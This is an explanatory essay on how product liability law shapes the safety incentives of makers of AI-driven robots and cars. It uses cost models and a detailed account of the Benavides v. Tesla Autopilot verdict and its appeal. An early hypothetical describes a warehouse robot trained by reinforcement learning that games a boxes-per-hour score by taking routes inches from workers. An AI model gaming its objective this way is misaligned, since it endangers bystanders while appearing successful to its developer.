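# How product liability shapes the safety of AI-controlled robots and vehicles

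## What product liability asks and what a robot's developer can change

Product liability is the law on when a product's maker or seller must pay for injuries the product causes. It now applies to embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a surgical robot or a humanoid. Lawyers and economists disagree about how the threat of paying affects the companies that build these machines. It may lead them to train and test their systems more safely, or to spend the same money on warnings, contracts and insurance.

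Much of such a machine's behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed line by line. Its developers therefore face the problem of alignment, which means getting the machine to do what they and its users intend without harming others, including in situations that its training did not cover.

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions and receives a numerical score for the results. The score counts boxes moved per hour but doesn't account for people nearby, so the robot learns fast routes that pass within inches of workers and still does well by its developer's measure. Or suppose a driving system trained on a large amount of ordinary traffic meets a mattress sliding off a trailer. Nothing in the training data resembles this scene, so the developer cannot predict whether the car will brake, swerve or carry on.

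### Safety work and risk shifting

Both developers could have done something earlier, at a price. Safety work covers changes to a system or its testing that lower the chance of harm:

- training data, for instance collecting or simulating rare scenes such as the mattress;
- objectives, for instance a penalty in the robot's score for passing close to people;
- testing, in simulation, on closed tracks and under supervision before release;
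- operating limits, which keep the system inside its operational design domain, the roads, places and conditions in which its developer designed it to work;
- monitoring of the machine, and of any person who supervises it;
- updates that correct faults in machines already in use.

Risk shifting moves the cost of harm to someone else and leaves the chance of harm where it was:

- disclaimers, in which the buyer gives up claims or accepts a limit on them;
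- indemnities, in which another firm (a hospital, a supplier) promises to cover the maker's losses;
- insurance;
- blame, meaning evidence and argument that the operator or the victim caused the accident.

Some measures can both reduce harm and help a developer in court. A warning reduces harm if it changes how people use a machine, but the same words deep in a manual may affect only the lawsuit. A driver-facing camera can trigger an alarm when the driver looks away, and its recording can later help the carmaker in court.

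### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness.

American product liability law has been called "strict" since the 1960s. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, traces the label to Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which set out a broad strict liability rule for defective products in 1965. (Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts often follow them.) The later products volume of the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced Section 402A and divides defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from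 the intended design, such as a badly soldered brake relay in a single robot. A design defect is a fault in the intended design, which every unit shares. A failure to warn means that warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate.

A claimant who need not prove carelessness must still prove one of these defects and show that it caused the injury. A product can injure someone while working exactly as it should. Open Casebook, a free collection of teaching materials, gives the example of Thomas Jenner, a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop. Nothing suggested that anything was wrong with his car, so the shop's owners had no product claim, even under strict liability.

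Learned behaviour usually raises the question of whether a robot's design is defective. If every robot in a fleet runs the same trained model, they all share any dangerous behaviour it has learned. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) also treats misbehaving AI models generally as a design issue, because a manufacturing defect is a flaw in how a particular item was built.

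Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. States differ on what each side must prove. The Third Restatement appears to require the claimant to propose the alternative design, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, describes the controversy over this requirement. California's standard jury instruction favors claimants more. Once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture,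 and that design's cost and other disadvantages.

These are much the same matters a jury would weigh in judging reasonable care. Ramakrishnan therefore treats the risk-utility test and the law on warnings as close to negligence in substance. Even the stricter parts of product law, in this account, mostly turn a strong suspicion of carelessness into a firm conclusion. "Strict" product liability thus falls far short of a duty to pay for every accident. Some legal systems also have a development-risk defence, under which a maker escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the relevant time.

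Neither alignment example fits the tests well. The warehouse robot was as fast as its buyer expected, but the person it injured was a worker who had not bought it. Product law has protected bystanders for decades, but Ramakrishnan argues that it still centres on consumers. For instance, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by someone injured when a third party turned the fertiliser into a weapon. The claimant could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

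The mattress case has a different difficulty. An automated search, not an engineer, chose the driving model's internal settings, so the victim's real complaint may be that the developer tested too little. An instruction to consider "an alternative design" addresses that complaint only indirectly. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, responds that claimants can use choices about data and testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but worries about how jurors will weigh those choices after the judge has told them to think about a finished object. This is a prediction, and jury cases such as the litigation over Tesla's Autopilot have only begun to provide evidence on it.

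### What a maker gains from testing

Economists reduce the maker's choice to a comparison of two costs. Care costs money, and it lowers expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss when one happens. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, define the efficient level of a robot maker's maintenance effort, *y*, as the one that makes

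C(y) + q(y)h

as small as possible. Here C is the cost of the effort, q the probability of an accident and h the harm. At the minimum, one more dollar of effort prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A maker that pays only a share *s* of the harm minimises C(y) + s·q(y)h instead, and it stops sooner.

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in use, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Expected harm is $5 million a year, from about 100 accidents. Testing that costs $2 million would cut the chance to 0.4% and expected harm to $2 million. The testing is worth buying if the maker pays for all the harm, because it saves the maker $3 million, but a maker that pays for only one third would save $1 million, which is less than the testing costs.

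| Share of harm the maker pays | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Two thirds | $3.33 million | $3.33 million |
| One third | $1.67 million | $2.67 million |

The break-even share is two thirds. A maker that considers only its own costs won't test the robots if the share is lower, even though testing would prevent 60 accidents a year and save society more than it costs.

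Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, put the same logic into a model of innovation. A firm's expected profit from a technology is b − rH, where b is the profit before liability, r the probability of injury and H the expected cost of liability after an injury. H depends on how likely the victim is to sue and on what a suit costs the firm. In the example, testing lowers r by 0.6 percentage points. If H is the full $50,000, testing saves $300 per robot in expected liability and costs $200. If H falls below about $33,300, testing costs more than it saves. In the model, a higher H discourages new technology that is riskier than the old but encourages new technology that is safer, so the claim that liability chills innovation is too simple.

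Several things reduce the share of the harm that the maker pays for. Some victims never learn that a robot hurt them. For example, a patient who recovers badly may blame the illness. Others know but can't afford to prove it. It makes no sense to spend $60,000 on expert witnesses to recover a $50,000 loss, and Ramakrishnan notes that independent experts on advanced AI are scarce, since many have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access. If 20% of the victims in the example never identify the cause, and 30% of the rest give up because proof costs too much, the maker pays for 56% of the harm. Testing then saves the maker $1.68 million, which is less than the testing costs. Disclaimers reduce the share further where courts enforce them, but not for harm to bystanders, who haven't signed one.

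Insolvency matters most when many machines fail together. A hundred scattered accidents will not ruin a large firm, but robots that run the same model can all have the same fault. If a bad update led each of 10,000 robots to cause a $50,000 injury, the damages would total $500 million, and a maker with $20 million in assets could pay only 4% of them.

Other factors raise the share. Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Galasso and Luo add that even when a firm is fully insured, a suit takes up staff time and hurts its reputation. The best measurements of how much companies respond to these pressures come from medical devices.

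The liability rule also affects whether testing saves the maker money. Suppose courts treat the $2 million of testing as reasonable care and apply negligence accurately. A maker that tests then owes nothing for the remaining accidents, while one that does not test owes its share of the full $5 million. Testing therefore saves the maker money once that share passes 40%, rather than two thirds. But negligence claimants have more to prove, which tends to lower the share.

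The difference disappears when compensation is full and courts are well informed. Langlais and Li model a monopoly whose robots switch between an autonomous mode, in which the maker is responsible for maintenance, and a human-driven mode, in which the user must take care. Negligence and strict liability both produce the efficient level of maintenance and care, but neither reliably produces the right amount of research into safer technology or the right number of robots. In the model, research widens the range of conditions in which the robot can run by itself. The monopoly may spend too much or too little on it whatever the liability rule, because its pricing and output depart from what is best for society.

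### Manufacturer residual liability

A crash caused by a mattress on the road may leave a victim with no one to sue, because the person at the wheel was careful and the car had no provable defect. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, attribute such accidents to a "design limitation", meaning that the robot meets an unforeseen circumstance and behaves in an undesired way. They distinguish this from a malfunction, such as a software bug, which ordinary product law can handle. Their proposal, "manufacturer residual liability", drops the defect requirement.

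If only the operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careless, one or both bear the loss, depending on local negligence law. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

Their model gives society's costs as

(wz/r)·p(x, y)·L + wx + zy + r

The operator uses the robot at level w and takes care x. The victim is active at level z and takes care y. The probability of an accident is p, the loss is L, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. The expected loss, (wz/r)·pL, is divided by r because better technology lowers it however much people use the robot. The efficient r satisfies (wz/r²)·pL = 1, which means the last dollar of research prevents a dollar of expected harm. Under the proposed rule, a manufacturer whose customers and bystanders all take due care pays a total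 of r + (wz/r)·pL, which it minimizes by choosing the efficient r.

Guerra and colleagues argue against letting courts decide whether a manufacturer did enough research, because judges have no direct knowledge of what safer technology was possible or what it would have cost. The manufacturer has that knowledge, and making it pay for the leftover accidents leaves it to decide how much research to do.

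They expect several forms of safety work to follow. A maker that stays liable for old machines has a reason to update them, replace them, or lease robots so that it can take them back. Safer robots would also be cheaper, since the price has to cover expected damages, so buyers could choose well without understanding the technology. However, careful operators owe no damages, so they have no reason to limit how much they use a robot. The maker can solve this by charging a fee per mile or per operation, set at (z/r)·pL, the expected damages from one more unit of use.

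The proposal covers less than its name suggests. It applies only when a human operator has some control over the robot, so it excludes fully autonomous machines. It also treats the manufacturer as a single firm and does not specify how that firm and its software suppliers would divide the cost of liability.

The weak point is that a manufacturer pays nothing if it can prove that the operator was careless, which gives it a strong incentive to build recording equipment into its robots. Guerra and colleagues welcome this because it keeps operators careful. In their model, courts know exactly how much care is due and everyone takes it, so manufacturers never escape liability this way. In practice, it is harder to take due care when supervising a machine that seldom errs. Galasso and Luo observe that drivers may find it more difficult to stay alert when they are not actively driving. If lapses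 are common and easy to record, a manufacturer could save more by spending a dollar on documenting them than on preventing the crash.

### Paying without a defect, and the case for negligence

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the more radical proposal that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it does even if they followed every known precaution. The essay is about AI in general, and it applies most directly to robots that run on the most advanced models.

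The legal model is the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for any resulting injuries, however careful they were. Weil argues that negligence law covers too few of the decisions that create risk. After a collision, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether the driver needed so large a car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood system. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so standard practice may not be enough, and it may be best to delay release. Only a firm that expects to pay for all the harm has a financial reason to wait.

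Weil explains in an online exchange about the proposal that the legal test has two parts. The activity must not be in common usage, and it must carry a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Training a frontier model easily meets the first part, because few organisations have the computers for it. Weil expects disagreement over the second. Driving is clearly in common usage, and household robots would be too if they sold well, so applying the proposal to embodied AI would probably take legislation rather than court rulings.

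Weil acknowledges that insolvency is a problem for this scheme too, because a developer already facing ruin has no financial reason to care whether a disaster is large or enormous. Weil suggests punitive damages for near misses. When a system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injury. The harm these payments can cover grows with the number of near misses before each disaster, so 1,000 near misses could cover up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. This idea may suit robots better than software, since a large fleet would probably have many minor collisions for every fatal one. Courts would still need a way to estimate the disaster that did not happen, which Weil leaves to future research. Weil also concedes that liability will not produce enough safety research, because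 the benefits of that research go to every developer. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) has since defended state liability law against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a system. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a medicine that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's search found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

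Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability is that it makes a developer bear all the costs of its product while others enjoy some of the benefits. A driving system that prevents crashes, for example, helps pedestrians and other drivers who pay its maker nothing. The maker may therefore withhold a worthwhile product, as vaccine makers probably did before Congress limited their liability. Weil proposes subsidizing the useful activity. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target a subsidy precisely enough, because a general subsidy leaves the developer just as keen to remove each function that might lead to a claim.

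Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. A negligence claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, and Weil thinks the opacity of AI will often make this impossible. In the example of the fleet of 10,000 robots, testing would have prevented 60 of 100 accidents, so each victim can say that it would more likely than not have prevented theirs. If testing would have prevented only 40, no victim could meet that standard, and the maker would owe nothing for 40 avoidable injuries a year. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard when the carelessness is clear. In one well-known federal case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

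On insolvency, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better than strict liability, because a careful firm can hope to owe nothing at all. The illustration is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause $200 billion of harm. With no precautions the chance is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and the last two columns follow from the figures:

| Regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss |
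|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in total, against $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, if a court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer chooses that regime, because $50 million with no liability is less than $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. On these numbers, negligence is enough to make the developer adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, unless fear for its reputation or its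 managers' careers moves it further. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both stronger regimes, but accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

Liability may also discourage a developer from finding out what is wrong with its robots. Testing produces records, and a record of a known danger helps a claimant prove causation and seek punitive damages. The $2 million of testing in the fleet example therefore exposes the developer to higher damages if it leaves a file describing the 0.4% of robots that will still hurt someone. Strict liability would not remove this exposure, since proof of bad conduct raises awards under any rule. Lawsuits do uncover facts afterwards. Ramakrishnan cites a study in which private litigation helped trigger car recalls, and notes that claimants who must prove negligence have more reason to investigate.

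Makers of products such as cars have a reason to look for faults because a regulator can investigate and order recalls. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development as a whole, and suggests that legislatures increase damages when a developer made no reasonable effort to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or did not hire competent outsiders to look for it. Ramakrishnan thinks even that would probably not be enough, and that independent reviewers should have legal power to check a developer's safety testing before anyone is hurt.

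## The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that Tesla was partly responsible for a death in a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) calls this the first major victory for plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case over Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot could operate, monitored drivers more closely, and made the car react to an obstacle it had detected. Tesla has appealed, so a higher court could still reduce or overturn the award.

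### The crash

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) set out the facts that the two sides largely accepted. George McGee bought a 2019 Model S early that year, partly because he thought it would help with his regular 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Autopilot combined cruise control that kept the car's distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane.

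On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road a few miles from his home. On roads like this, the cruise control goes no faster than 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, while Autosteer kept working. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, while he was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

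Tesla relied on McGee's admissions. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that it was his job to react to stop signs. The plaintiffs relied on his testimony that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

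### Which claims reached the jury

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim that no reasonable jury could accept. In deciding the request, she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Her June 2025 order therefore shows which arguments a jury could reasonably accept, but she did not rule on whether any of them were true.

Tesla's main argument was that McGee alone caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, and a jury could find that Autopilot's design had led McGee to rely on it too much.

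Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. The manufacturing-defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had asked her to keep this claim open because experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in developing AI software. She refused, which fits the view that learned behaviour is normally a question of design. The negligent-misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires claimants to have relied on the false statement themselves. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders and had not relied on anything Tesla said.

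The claims for design defect and failure to warn went to trial. The design claim rested on three alleged faults.

### Roads that Autopilot was not designed for

Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road was outside Autopilot's operational design domain because it had cross traffic, cyclists, sharp curves and no central divider. Tesla still let drivers use the system there.

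A witness for Tesla admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to the roads it was intended for and had chosen not to. The car's navigation system could identify the type of road and its curvature, and the car already limited its speed based on the type of road. General Motors confined its own system, Super Cruise, to the same kind of roads. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, had recommended this kind of limit to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, but Tesla did not respond.

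Mary Cummings, an AI safety specialist and one of the plaintiffs' experts, linked this fault to how Tesla trained its system. According to the manual, Tesla labelled barriers for the car's vision software only on or near freeways and highways. Cummings concluded that Autopilot effectively could not detect some obstacles on other roads.

Tesla replied that Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, meaning that it steers and controls speed but the driver must supervise it at all times and decide when to use it. No industry standard required Tesla to limit Autopilot to certain roads. Tesla argued that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla added that no such limit would have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone. Bloom was not persuaded that the driver's judgment had to be the only safeguard.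 Tesla itself blocked Autopilot when a seat belt was unfastened or a door was open.

The plaintiffs' strongest point is probably that Tesla could have geofenced Autopilot, because the technology was already in the car and a competitor was using something similar. Liability on this ground gives developers a reason to make their software enforce the limits in their manuals. A developer could instead claim that its system works on more roads, but it would then have to defend the system's performance on them. Either response is better than a limit that exists only in the manual. However, a geofence only prevents the system from being used at places such as rural junctions, and does not make it better at handling them.

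### Watching the driver

The 2019 Model S monitored the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one per commute. He learned to pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on. According to the car's logs, this took him 2.5 minutes on average, and he used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused a second.

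Cummings argued that Tesla should have used a camera to watch the driver's face. The safety board had already called steering force a poor measure of attention. Tesla replied that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a quicker warning for drivers who let go of the wheel would not have helped. Bloom thought this was the plaintiffs' point, because McGee had a hand on the wheel and still wasn't watching the road.

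The plaintiffs' other expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, proposed suspending Autopilot for one week after a strikeout. Tesla objected that this would have changed the timing of every earlier strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available on the day of the crash. Bloom found the objection persuasive but left it to the jury.

Moore also thought that the prospect of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. He based this partly on conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an "empirical study" although he had kept no record of who they were. Bloom agreed with Tesla that the term was a poor description but allowed the opinion, because engineers may testify from experience. She added that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension itself and would hardly have done so without considering its safety benefit. The evidence was enough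 to admit his opinion, but it does not measure how much suspensions improve drivers' attention.

A finding of defect would give manufacturers a reason to add cameras, suspend Autopilot for longer and monitor their own data more closely. Tesla's logs helped both sides. Guerra and colleagues expected manufacturers to record operators' carelessness so that they could avoid liability for it. The logs did show that McGee was careless, but they also showed that Tesla had evidence of his misuse for three months and did little about it. A developer that collects such data therefore has a reason to act on it.

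### No warning and no braking

Video from the car shows that it detected a stop sign 61 metres ahead, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a vehicle. At 62 mph, the car would cover 61 metres in a little over two seconds. Its collision warning and automatic emergency brake could work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. Moore thought an audible alert or automatic braking when the car detected the obstacles would have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

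Tesla answered that it had designed these functions for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. It added that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year to support this claim. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, because they differed too much from the crash. She allowed his night-time tests at about 60 mph, even though the cars' driver-assistance systems were switched off. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled his car's emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

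The choice of legal test mattered most for this fault. Neither of the plaintiffs' experts could name a 2019 car that would have stopped. Moore had not firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated, and he thought it probably had not because of the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the car's speed. If Florida had required proof of a reasonable alternative design, the plaintiffs might well have lost on this point. But in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that strict liability does not require such proof. The plaintiffs could rely on the consumer-expectations test, so they had to show only that an ordinary driver would have expected a warning or braking.

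Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had helped create that expectation. In 2016, he said that the radar would detect anything dense in the car's path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car should not hit it.

Of the three alleged faults, this one comes closest to an alignment problem, because the car detected the danger and did not do what its user wanted. Fixing it could mean training the system on more junctions and parked vehicles, and testing how detection leads to action. It could also mean making the car brake more readily. However, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in the appeal, warns that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more stops for threats that do not exist, and that some of these could lead to rear-end collisions. This objection has less force against an audible warning, because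 a false chime is less dangerous than false braking.

### Warnings, training and "beta" software

The manual contained several pages of warnings about Autopilot, including one that drivers should never depend on it to avoid a collision. McGee had not read them. In Florida, failing to read the warnings normally defeats a claim that they were inadequate. Bloom made an exception because the manual was an electronic document on the car's touchscreen and Cummings considered it hard to access. A jury could therefore decide that Tesla was at fault for McGee not reading it.

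The driver did receive Autopilot's messages on the display to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not mention injury or death. Under Florida law, that made them closer to instructions than warnings. Tesla also argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everyone knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and she left that question to the jury.

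The easiest way for a carmaker to satisfy this part of the order is to display a warning about death on the screen. This might help a driver new to the system, but it seems less likely to have changed the behaviour of McGee, who had already ignored dozens of alerts.

Bloom was stricter about two of Moore's other opinions. She excluded his view that Tesla gave owners too little training, because he did not say what the training should have covered or how it would have prevented the crash. She also excluded his view that it was dangerous to sell a car with "beta" software, a term for software that is nearly finished but still in testing. Moore had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or why a beta version carried more risk.

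Bloom allowed Cummings to give her opinion on training because more evidence supported it. Tesla's witnesses had acknowledged that drivers mostly learn Autopilot by trial and error, and other carmakers had announced training for their dealers. Cummings could also testify about beta software, but only because Tesla had not challenged her on it. Bloom's treatment of Moore suggests that releasing unfinished software is not enough to prove a defect. A claimant has to connect the lack of testing to a particular danger, which is difficult without access to the developer's test results.

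### Marketing as evidence

Tesla's advertising still mattered after the misrepresentation claim failed, because it could show what ordinary drivers expected and whether the danger was obvious to them. A Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but parts of the commercial were staged, and a car crashed during filming. Musk said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

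No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard these statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. This did not matter when Bloom analyzed whether the danger was obvious, because that test concerns a reasonable person rather than a particular driver. The law is different when buyers sue over the advertising itself. In a separate case described in Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that buyers cannot sue as a group without proof that all of them saw the statement in question.

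Direct evidence of confusion was limited. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. That is a small share, but it would be a large number of people across a whole fleet. Cummings had no study showing that the name confused users. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Musk's statements had unfairly prejudiced the jury.

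A rule that lets juries consider marketing gives companies a reason to describe their systems modestly, which could make drivers more careful. But a company can also lower the standard for its product by promising less, without improving the product. This makes the consumer-expectations test less effective at encouraging safety work. The risk-utility test has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

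### The $243 million award

The jury put the compensatory loss at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

According to Autoblog, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share, about $86 million, whereas the new European directive would let the victims claim the whole compensatory loss from the manufacturer.

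Electrek reports that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. If Tesla considered only the money at stake in this case, and losing meant an award of this size, refusing made sense as long as it thought its chance of losing was below 25%.

The punitive damages are the part of the award most likely to change. Tesla argues that Florida law does not allow them in this case. If the court disagrees, Tesla argues that state law limits them to three times its share of the compensatory damages, and that the US Constitution limits them to the same amount as that share. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome if the compensatory award stayed the same.

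| Punitive damages | Tesla's total payment | As a share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, as awarded | $242.6 million | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $170.4 million | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $85.2 million | 66% |
| None | $42.6 million | 33% |

With compensatory damages alone, Tesla's share would be well below the two-thirds at which testing broke even in the earlier robot example, but with the full award it is far above that. But the table covers only one crash, which led to a verdict. Many victims never sue, or lose when they do, so Tesla's average payment per crash could be well below the harm even if the award is upheld.

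Tesla has also asked to have total compensatory damages cut to $69 million. If punitive damages equaled its share of that amount, Tesla would pay about $45.5 million in all, less than the settlement offer it refused.

It is hard to tell which conduct the jury wanted to punish. In Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a law professor infers that the jury accepted the arguments about Autopilot's operating limits and driver monitoring. The professor also points to suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would normally keep. In October 2025, after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash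 verdict*.

The plaintiffs also wanted to use other Autopilot crashes to show that Tesla knew about the danger, according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side. Tesla says Bloom wrongly let the jury hear about crashes that were too different from this one. A company that thinks the jury was punishing the design has a reason to change its driving software, but one that thinks the jury was punishing the concealment of data might improve only its record-keeping.

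### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she concluded the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. She had already rejected several of Tesla's arguments in June 2025, including the claims that McGee was the only cause of the crash and that Tesla had no duty to warn him.

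Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, together with insurance, technology and tort-reform groups, relies on Florida's state-of-the-art statute, section 768.1257, which requires a court to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the maker produced it. The groups argue that in 2019, geofencing, camera-based monitoring and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were neither industry custom nor widely available, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them.

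This argument is strongest on braking, since the plaintiffs identified no car that could have stopped. It is weaker on geofencing, because the statute refers to knowledge rather than to what most carmakers did, and Tesla's own witness admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to its intended roads. Florida courts also treat compliance with industry standards as evidence, but not proof, that a product is not defective.

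The groups also describe the verdict as an "innovation tax". In their view, the jury punished Tesla for adding one helpful technology without adding several more. They warn that carmakers may respond by leaving out driver assistance altogether, and that more people would die in ordinary crashes as a result. The verdict is too recent for this prediction to have been tested.

In Galasso and Luo's model, the effect depends on whether Autopilot, as drivers used it, prevented more crashes than it caused. Tesla published figures that purported to show it was much safer. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much control it had over the car. A carmaker could fix that without removing the technology. The groups' argument would be more convincing if courts made carmakers pay for every crash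 involving driver assistance, even when the system had good monitoring and enforced limits.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that advocates free enterprise, addresses only punitive damages. For these, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the Foundation compares to criminal manslaughter. It argues that Tesla's conduct fell far short of that standard because the company followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less to blame than the driver. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share.

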